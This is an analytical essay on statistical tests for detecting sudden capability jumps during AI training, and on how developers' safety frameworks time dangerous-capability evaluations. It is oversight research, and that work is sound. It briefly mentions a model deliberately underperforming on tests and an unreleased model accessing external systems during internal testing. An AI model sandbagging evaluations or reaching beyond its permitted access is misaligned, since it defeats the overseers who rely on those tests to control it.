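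Widening Δ to five intervals doesn't reduce the noise, because the formula still uses only three scores. It also dates the jump less precisely, since five checkpoints share the same expected acceleration. This matters less on the low-noise curves that Chen and colleagues studied.

The formula has no threshold either, so it returns a date even for a curve that bends only slightly. Chen and colleagues trained some models with a penalty on attention between grammatical partners. In those models, they dated an early break in the loss at about 6,000 steps, but marked no onset for grammatical structure or BLiMP accuracy because neither onset was clear. They used their own judgement to leave these unmarked, whereas the formula would have returned dates for both.

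Aoyama and colleagues fitted connected straight lines to a measure of induction heads and took the first knot, where two lines meet, as the time of emergence. They computed the measure by showing the model 50 random tokens twice and recording how much attention went from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. They also used the slope after the knot to measure the speed of the change.

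Measuring the timing of the change (the knot) separately from its speed (the slope) proved useful. Changing the batch size moved the knot but had no clear effect on the slope. Training on text with more repeated word pairs made the slope steeper without clearly moving the knot. A jump test would have shown only whether there was a jump in each case, and that result would also have depended on the checkpoint spacing.

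The fit still can't resolve changes that happen between checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints per model, one every million tokens early on but only one every 100 million after the first 100 million. In their runs with the largest batches, induction heads emerge at about 400 million tokens, so a steep segment there may span a single checkpoint interval.

Change-point methods compare whole stretches of a series. Manna and colleagues used two of them. CUSUM looks for the split with the largest difference in means, and ruptures looks for a shift in the whole distribution.

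The two methods usually dated the change thousands of steps apart in a run of 30,800 steps. For sentences that test transitive verbs, CUSUM put the change at step 350 and ruptures put it at step 6,850. For causative verbs, CUSUM put it at step 30,000 and ruptures at step 8,200. CUSUM put the change at step 350, the second checkpoint, for about a third of the categories that the model got right early. The ruptures dates for those categories were all between steps 3,450 and 9,750.

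Part of the explanation may be that this CUSUM gives every split equal weight. With 51 scores and 1-point errors, the difference between means has a standard error of 0.28 points at the midpoint but 0.72 points if only two scores come before the split. Chance differences are therefore largest near the ends. Dividing each difference by its standard error would correct this. Manna and colleagues had no independent record of when the model learned each rule, so we can't tell from their data which dates are right. This is a reason to report dates from more than one method.

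All of these methods use the complete curve. An alarm during training can use only the scores so far, as the original CUSUM from 1954 does. At each checkpoint, it takes the latest score's excess over the old level, in standard deviations, subtracts a small allowance, often 0.5, and adds the result to a running total. The total can't go below zero, and the alarm sounds when it passes a threshold. With a threshold of 5, a 5-point gain in our example adds 4.5 at each checkpoint and triggers the alarm at the second one. A 1-point gain adds only 0.5 each time and takes about ten checkpoints. The delay is useful because a single noisy score usually won't trigger the alarm.

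### How jump tests compare on simulated prices

We can't use dates from real curves to measure how often a detector is wrong, so financial economists simulate prices and add the jumps themselves. Dumitru and Urga compared nine tests on 10,000 simulated days. The table shows results for four of them, using five-minute returns and a stated false-alarm rate of 5%. In the third column, volatility changes so sharply that it produces extreme returns without any jumps. In the last column, jumps arrive once every two days on average, and the percentages are adjusted for differences in the false-alarm rate.

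| Test | False alarms, ordinary volatility (%) | False alarms, extreme volatility (%) | Jump days detected (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bipower | 5.3 | 9.7 | 73 |
| Lee–Mykland | 7.4 | 48.2 | 80 |
| Median of three neighbours | 5.2 | 10.2 | 75 |
| Swap variance | 8.6 | 16.3 | 73 |

The median test takes the median of every three neighbouring absolute returns and replaces BV with a sum of the squares of these medians, so an isolated jump drops out. Lee–Mykland finds the most jumps of these four tests, but it raises intolerably many false alarms when volatility is extreme. Sparse data hurt both Lee–Mykland and the bipower test. With half-hour returns, about a dozen a day, Lee–Mykland detected 54% of jump days and the bipower test detected 40%.

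Measurement noise changed which spacing between returns worked best. With a medium amount of noise, the bipower test found 55% of jump days using one-second returns, 76% using one-minute returns and 69% using five-minute returns. A developer faces the same trade-off when evaluating checkpoints more often without reducing the errors in each score.

On real prices for IBM shares, the Lee–Mykland test flagged jumps on 97% of days with one-minute returns, the bipower test on 77% and the median test on 45%. With ten-minute returns, the figures fell to 29%, 20% and 19%. Dumitru and Urga suspect that the one-minute figures are higher because one-minute data contain many zero returns, which pull BV down but affect the median less. The median test may therefore suit small benchmarks, where scores often repeat and so produce zero changes.

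They suggest accepting a flag only if it appears again at another sampling interval or with another test. In one version, the bipower test had to flag a day with five-minute returns and also with either one-minute or fifteen-minute returns. It still found 62% of the jumps in noisy simulated data, and only 0.25% of its results were spurious. If there are enough checkpoints, one can imitate this by thinning them.

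Maneesoonthorn and colleagues examined ten tests on days when the price and its volatility could jump together. As the volatility jump grew, Lee–Mykland gave more false alarms, while a closely related test by Andersen, Bollerslev and Dobrev lost much of its power to detect price jumps. Dumitru and Urga had treated the two as one test because they differ mainly in their critical values. In Maneesoonthorn and colleagues' comparison, however, Lee–Mykland estimated volatility from the last ten returns, and the related test used the whole day. Just after volatility rises, the last ten returns still reflect the calmer period, so the first large movements look like jumps. The whole-day estimate includes the volatile period, which makes a real jump look ordinary.

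Something similar could happen in training if scores start to fluctuate more when a model solves its first problems. The bipower, median and swap-variance tests kept their false-alarm rates fairly steady in these simulations, although they too missed more small jumps. However, none of the simulated prices had a trend like a capability curve's. Laurent and Shi's simulations suggest that the Lee–Mykland test would lose much of its advantage on such a curve unless one removed the trend first.

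Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Testing for Jumps in a Discretely Observed Price Process*, change the sampling times rather than the calculation, recording a price only when it has moved by a set amount since the last record. A jump ends the interval at once and overshoots that amount, so later movements don't dilute it. In their simulations, this found more jumps than equally spaced sampling with the same expected number of observations. A developer could copy the idea by continuously tracking a score that takes little compute and saving an extra checkpoint whenever the score moves by a set amount, though the standard bipower theory wouldn't cover the resulting series.

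### Trials on neural networks

The most careful test of alarms during training concerns a loss of ability. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained small image encoders (networks that turn pictures into lists of numbers) on synthetic pictures. A simulator generated each picture from three known quantities, so Kakati could measure at every checkpoint how accurately a simple linear model recovered those quantities from the encoder's output. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, this accuracy rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak.

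Kakati then asked whether signals that need no knowledge of the three quantities, such as the training loss, would have revealed the decline. The trial used CUSUM and two related rules, EWMA and Page–Hinkley. EWMA tracks an average that gives recent values more weight, and Page–Hinkley measures how far a running total has moved from its previous low or high. The thresholds came from separate control runs. An alarm counted as timely if it fell within ten epochs (passes of 64,000 training examples) of the onset, which usually meant within one checkpoint before or after it.

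The best combinations of signal, rule and calibration caught 9 of 26 declines in time. They used three different signals and gave false alarms in 2 to 7 of the 13 runs without a decline. Combinations using the training loss caught at most 4 declines. The figure of 9 overstates performance, because Kakati selected the best of more than 150 combinations after seeing the results.

The main problem was the signals rather than the rules. The ordinary signals didn't register the declines, and most of them kept improving. Kakati had first computed one signal, by mistake, using knowledge of the simulator's three quantities. With that signal, CUSUM and EWMA caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines, with at most one false alarm. A detector applied directly to a capability score has an easier task, but someone who monitors only the loss may miss an abrupt change whatever statistic they use.

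Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, compared their own complex detector with a simple one on training runs of a small image classifier. During these runs, they froze layers, removed weights or lowered the learning rate at known steps. Their detector estimates how many independent directions of movement a single logged series reflects. The simple one averages the absolute change between successive values of the weight norm, the overall size of the model's parameters.

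When the intervention always came at the same step, each detector missed only one strong intervention and gave no false alarms, but the simple rule's median delay was half as long. When the time varied, the simple rule caught every intervention without a false alarm, while the complex detector missed some and raised alarms in unchanged runs. Turning off part of training is a much cruder event than learning a skill, and the log had a value for every update, but the result is still a reason to include a simple rule for comparison in any trial of the bipower test.

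The strongest headline figure comes from *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), a study of grokking. In grokking, a model first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to solve new ones. At each point in training, Xu measured how strongly the last 3 to 10 weight updates moved in each of their main directions. Before the model generalised, the gap in strength between the second and third directions shrank by a factor of 33 to 43 on average, depending on the task. Xu reports this pattern in 24 of 24 runs with delayed generalisation and in 1 of 24 controls.

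These numbers are not a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, because the controls were trained without weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters and affects both the gap and the chance of grokking. The one exception among the controls eventually generalised too. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the signal responds to an approaching gain or to weight decay. In the arithmetic runs, a related ratio already differed early in training, at 1.40 with weight decay and 2.58 without.

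Xu also measured the shrinkage up to the known moment of generalisation and set no threshold in advance. The gap shrank in the control runs too, but more gradually. In a language model trained on children's stories, the loss changed about five windows before the gap did, which would make the gap a late signal. A fair test would need runs with identical settings in which some models generalise and others don't.

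### A study that would settle the matter

None of these trials compares the bipower test with other detectors on capability gains. A useful study would begin with changes that the researchers planted, so that their dates and shapes are known. The researchers could take a public series of checkpoints, record the model's answer to every question at each one, and find long stretches where the score is flat. On a test of 1,000 questions, changing 50 wrong answers to right ones from a certain checkpoint onwards creates a lasting 5-point jump. Changing them in groups across two, four, ten or thirty intervals creates steep rises of the same size.

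Planting gains in real evaluation answers preserves the noise, repeated scores and dependence that simulated curves would have to imitate. The altered answers should still switch back to wrong occasionally, as often as other answers that the model usually gets right.

Planted changes can't show whether real learning looks like either shape, so the second part needs real transitions. Induction heads are a good choice because the formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts roughly when they form, and an attention measure can date them without relying on a benchmark. Public checkpoints help less here. Aoyama and colleagues found that only the Pythia family had checkpoints early enough. OLMo's first came after 4 billion tokens, by which time the transition was probably over.

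The researchers would therefore train small models themselves and save them every few updates around the time the transition is predicted. They could then measure how long the transition takes. Next, they would run each detector on only every second, fifth, tenth or fiftieth checkpoint to find the spacing at which it starts to classify the transition as a jump. They would use at least ten random seeds and measure both accuracy and log-probability to check whether the result depends on one run or one metric. For controls, the addition models of Zhao and colleagues are better than runs with different settings, because some seeds learned the task and others failed under the same conditions.

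The comparison should cover the bipower test with and without skipping, the median test, both Lee–Mykland versions, CUSUM, the step-versus-ramp test, and the simple rule of flagging the largest increment. Researchers should choose every threshold, block length and window using one set of runs, then measure errors on another.

Measuring a detector's false alarm rate takes more control runs than these trials have used. If a detector raises no false alarms in 13 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 21% at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a false alarm. False alarms also add up across benchmarks, and testing all 67 BLiMP categories at the 5% level gives more than three per run on average. Dividing the level by 67 fixes this but makes real jumps harder to detect. Scores from the same checkpoint often rise and fall together, so it would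 be better to record the largest statistic across all categories in each control run and set the threshold from those maxima.

For each detector, the study should report how often it finds planted jumps, how often it flags planted rises of each length, and its detection delay. The delay should be measured from the true onset to the first alarm raised using only the scores available at that point. It should be given in training steps, because two checkpoints span a different number of steps at each checkpoint spacing. Methods designed for complete curves would have to be rerun after each new checkpoint, and their false-alarm rate should account for all of those repeated tests.

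Detectors should be compared at the same false-alarm rate. The bipower test would be worth its extra complexity if it found more planted jumps than the largest-increment rule without flagging more of the ten-interval rises. If it did so only on curves with hundreds of checkpoints and very small errors, developers would know to use it only on logs like those.

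## What a jump alarm could be used for

Even an accurate detector is useful only if its alarms change what a developer does. Developers would most likely use them to decide when to test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or automating a cyberattack. Many large developers explain in published safety frameworks when they run these tests.

### How developers time their tests

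Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Under it, the company would test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without improvements in method. The company would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

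Anthropic aimed to have the tests trigger early, at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become a real concern. In the worst case, a model just misses the trigger at one test and has four times the effective compute by the next. It would still be a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 below the level of concern, so training can continue while staff run the tests. But this works only if capability grows fairly smoothly with compute. If a dangerous ability arrived all at once between two tests, the safety margin would give no protection.

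In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because frequent deadlines had left teams too little time for thorough testing. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) also admits that its methods couldn't confidently predict the size of the buffer. The company considered this a minimal risk as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

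The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 no longer includes the fourfold rule, which used fixed steps in compute. Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

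Other developers combine these approaches, as the excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) show. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The table gives the rules as of December 2025.

| Developer | When it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Before the first external release of a new frontier model; for later versions, after meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance |
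| Microsoft | During pre-training, after it, before deployment, and at least every six months |
| Amazon | During training, before deployment, and before major updates |
| Meta | On a first checkpoint, then in more depth if the model does well enough |
| Naver | Every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold |

OpenAI's rules at that time covered every frontier model it planned to release, and small updates that brought unexpectedly large gains. If its forecasts suggested a severe risk before release, it would also choose a checkpoint to assess during development. The company announced in August 2026 that it was preparing a new version of the rules. The commitment in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is loose, since risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle".

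The European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, combines several kinds of trigger for evaluating a model. Signatories run light, mostly automated tests at points they set by time, training compute, stage of development or similar measures. They then test more broadly or deeply depending on the results, and carry out a full risk assessment at least before putting the model on the market.

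### Where an alarm would fit

Thorough tests take time. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, automated benchmark comparisons take days. Tests of whether a model removes a specific obstacle to serious harm can take up to a couple of weeks once the model is near a level of concern. Trials in which novices attempt a simulated attack with and without the model's help cost so much that developers may not be able to run them for every model.

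A developer can run automated tests often and use the results to decide when to bring in experts for the expensive tests, which it can't run at every checkpoint. Anthropic's 2023 policy already allowed for this, with later, harder tests run only if earlier ones showed warning signs. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers have begun to build dashboards that track automated scores in real time and flag models with capability jumps, although this was not yet established practice in 2025. A bipower test could be one way to decide what counts as a jump on such a dashboard.

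A jump alarm would be most useful late in a run with widely spaced tests. If a developer tests after every fourfold increase in compute and the run ends on a scheduled test, three quarters of the run's compute falls between the last two tests. An alarm could prompt an extra test in that gap.

Some risks also arise before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability needs safeguards during development, regardless of deployment plans. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet that level in cybersecurity. An unreleased model had also accessed external systems during internal testing. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety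 Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Hillebrandt (2023) makes the most ambitious proposal. In *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, he suggests testing increasingly often as a run approaches the performance of the best existing model, and stopping training automatically if the tests detect a discontinuity or a kink. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) asks only that companies monitor for surprises during training and tell governments how they do it, since nobody can predict capabilities perfectly from compute and data.

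A bipower alarm would also pick up sudden drops in scores, since it responds to changes in either direction. The Frontier Model Forum recommends more thorough testing when scores are unexpectedly low, because the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

### Why testing should not wait for a jump

A developer could go further and run thorough tests only after a jump. But a jump may take a model past the level its safeguards can handle before anyone has noticed it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They warn that capabilities can improve rapidly and unpredictably, possibly before adequate safeguards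 exist, and recommend building safety margins into the thresholds that call for new safeguards.

Waiting for an alarm is especially risky because safeguards can take much longer to build than a jump takes to happen. In 2023, Anthropic expected that protecting its most dangerous future models from theft by governments would probably require new security research and several years of planning. An alarm on the day a model gains a dangerous ability would be useful for pausing the run, but it would come years too late to start that work. Regular tests with a safety margin can at least show that a model is getting close to that ability.

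Waiting for a large gain before testing is also circular, because the developer needs some other measurement to notice the gain, and that measurement may not cover the dangerous skill. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. An alarm attached to existing benchmarks wouldn't help with those risks, because it can't detect a jump in a skill that nobody measures.

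This objection doesn't apply to an alarm that only adds tests. If the scheduled tests go ahead regardless, a missed jump leaves the developer no worse off than having no alarm. It would be dangerous to postpone a scheduled test because the alarm hasn't gone off, especially since the bipower test often misses real jumps.

If progress is approximately continuous, as Google DeepMind's safety researchers assume, a fixed schedule should work well and the alarm should rarely sound. The alarm is most valuable if that assumption fails, which is also when the schedule's safety margin is least reliable, so there is a reasonable case for having both.

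### What a bipower alarm would miss

The bipower test is calculated over a whole window of increments, so it can't flag a jump until the window ends. If a developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and tests separate windows of 50 increments, the delay for a jump at a random point averages 25 checkpoints, or 25,000 steps.

Repeating the test at every checkpoint, always on the latest 50 increments, shortens the wait but creates a different problem. Suppose a score has been flat at 20% and then begins a smooth rise of 5 points per checkpoint. Without noise, the test gives these results:

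| Checkpoints since the rise began | Score (%) | Bipower ratio | Flag at the 5% level? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 30 | 0.79 | Yes |
| 3 | 35 | 1.05 | No |
| 4 | 40 | 1.18 | No |

The flag disappears at the third checkpoint, while the model is still improving as fast as before. A real jump followed by a flat stretch would keep the ratio at 0. An operator needs about two more checkpoints after the first flag to distinguish a jump from sustained fast improvement, and should not treat the flag's disappearance as a sign of safety. To be safe, the operator should investigate as soon as the first flag appears.

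Dangerous-capability tests are run far too rarely to supply the data, and only cheap automated scores could be frequent enough. Hillebrandt suggests shortening the test intervals exponentially after 10²² operations of training compute and never training beyond 10²⁶. Compute grows ten-thousandfold between those points, which leaves room for only six fourfold steps. With six increments, the ratio would have to fall below 0.48 for the jump test to raise a flag at the 5% level, and the test is unreliable with so few. Exponentially shortening the intervals would also violate the jump test's assumption that the spacing is equal or changes only slowly.

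The ratio also doesn't depend on how high the score is, because it uses only changes in the score. A rise from 1% to 6% gives the same result as a rise from 60% to 65% if the surrounding fluctuations are the same, even though the second may take a model past a dangerous level of capability while the first leaves it with very little.

A score can rise smoothly past such a level without triggering a flag. Anthropic's 2023 policy set the warning threshold for autonomous replication at success on half of a set of tasks. If a model's score on such a set climbed from 30% to 70% at one point per checkpoint, the bipower ratio would be 1.53, as far from a flag as the ratio can reasonably get. A simpler rule, such as calling in experts once the score passes 40%, would give ten checkpoints' notice before the threshold. Developers need a rule of this kind whether or not they use a jump alarm.

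Changes in the training procedure can cause the opposite error. A model may do badly on a benchmark until fine-tuning teaches it to follow instructions, so its score can jump at the first fine-tuned checkpoint. The jump in the score would be real, but most of the ability may have been there already. For this reason, Anthropic planned to fine-tune copies of its models partway through training. It would make sense to fine-tune every tested checkpoint in the same way, or to start a new window at each change of training stage.

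### Counting false alarms

Suppose a developer follows 40 benchmarks during a run and divides the run into 20 windows. That makes 800 tests. If each has exactly a 1% chance of a false alarm, the expected number of false flags is

40 × 20 × 0.01 = 8

If the tests are independent, a run without jumps will usually produce between 3 and 14 false flags, and the chance of none is about 0.03%. Scores on related benchmarks tend to move together, so the false flags may cluster, but the average is still eight. Noise, repeated scores or the small number of increments in each window could raise the true error rate above 1%, and a rate of 2% would double the average to sixteen.

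Real jumps could easily get lost among these flags. If two of the 800 windows contain a jump and the test finds half of them, there will be about one correct flag for every eight false ones. If experts spent two weeks testing each flag, they would spend sixteen weeks on false alarms. Stopping the run automatically each time, as Hillebrandt proposes, would be worse. He recognises the problem of multiple tests and suggests correcting for it with randomisation.

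A stricter significance level reduces false alarms but also makes the test miss more small jumps. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the run at about 5%, each test would need a level of about 0.006%. In a window of 50 increments with steady volatility, that level lowers the threshold for the ratio from 0.74 to 0.58. If the score's diffusion has a standard deviation of 5 points over the window, the smallest jump that brings the expected ratio down to the threshold grows from about 4 points to about 6. The normal approximation is also least reliable at such extreme probabilities.

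A better solution is to run a quick check on each flag before acting on it. The developer could score the same checkpoints on a second set of questions about the same skill and require another flag at the 5% level. If the errors on the two sets were independent, an average of only 0.4 of the eight false flags would remain. Fluctuations in the model itself could appear on both sets, so checking whether the gain persists at the next checkpoint would also help.

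### Jumps between released models

News reports of a capability jump usually compare a new model with its predecessor. Suppose a company's model scores 30% on a benchmark in March and its successor scores 70% in September. The successor may have climbed from 0% to 70% in hundreds of small, even steps, in which case a test for jumps during its training would find none. Conversely, comparing finished models can miss a jump that happened during training, such as the formation of induction heads, which occurs within the first few per cent of training in large models.

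The capability gap between two releases can also come from better tools or from more time to reason before answering. OpenAI notes in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without major new training. It gives this as a reason for automated tests that it can run more often.

A large capability gap between releases matters when deciding whether to reassess risks, whatever caused it. The Frontier Model Forum considers it informative when a new generation departs from the historical pattern, even though nobody can yet reliably translate benchmark gains into real-world abilities. But the bipower test is unsuited to finding such departures, because ten releases provide only nine increments, at irregular intervals and from separate training runs. It is simpler to forecast the next model's score from earlier models' scores and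 check how far off the forecast is.

One of Anthropic's current thresholds depends on this kind of comparison. The company would consider AI research dramatically accelerated if overall capabilities advanced at twice the expected rate and automation of research was a plausible main cause. The rate would also have to be twice the fastest one sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. A steeper trend could meet the rate requirements without any jump, so the right detector would look for a change in slope.
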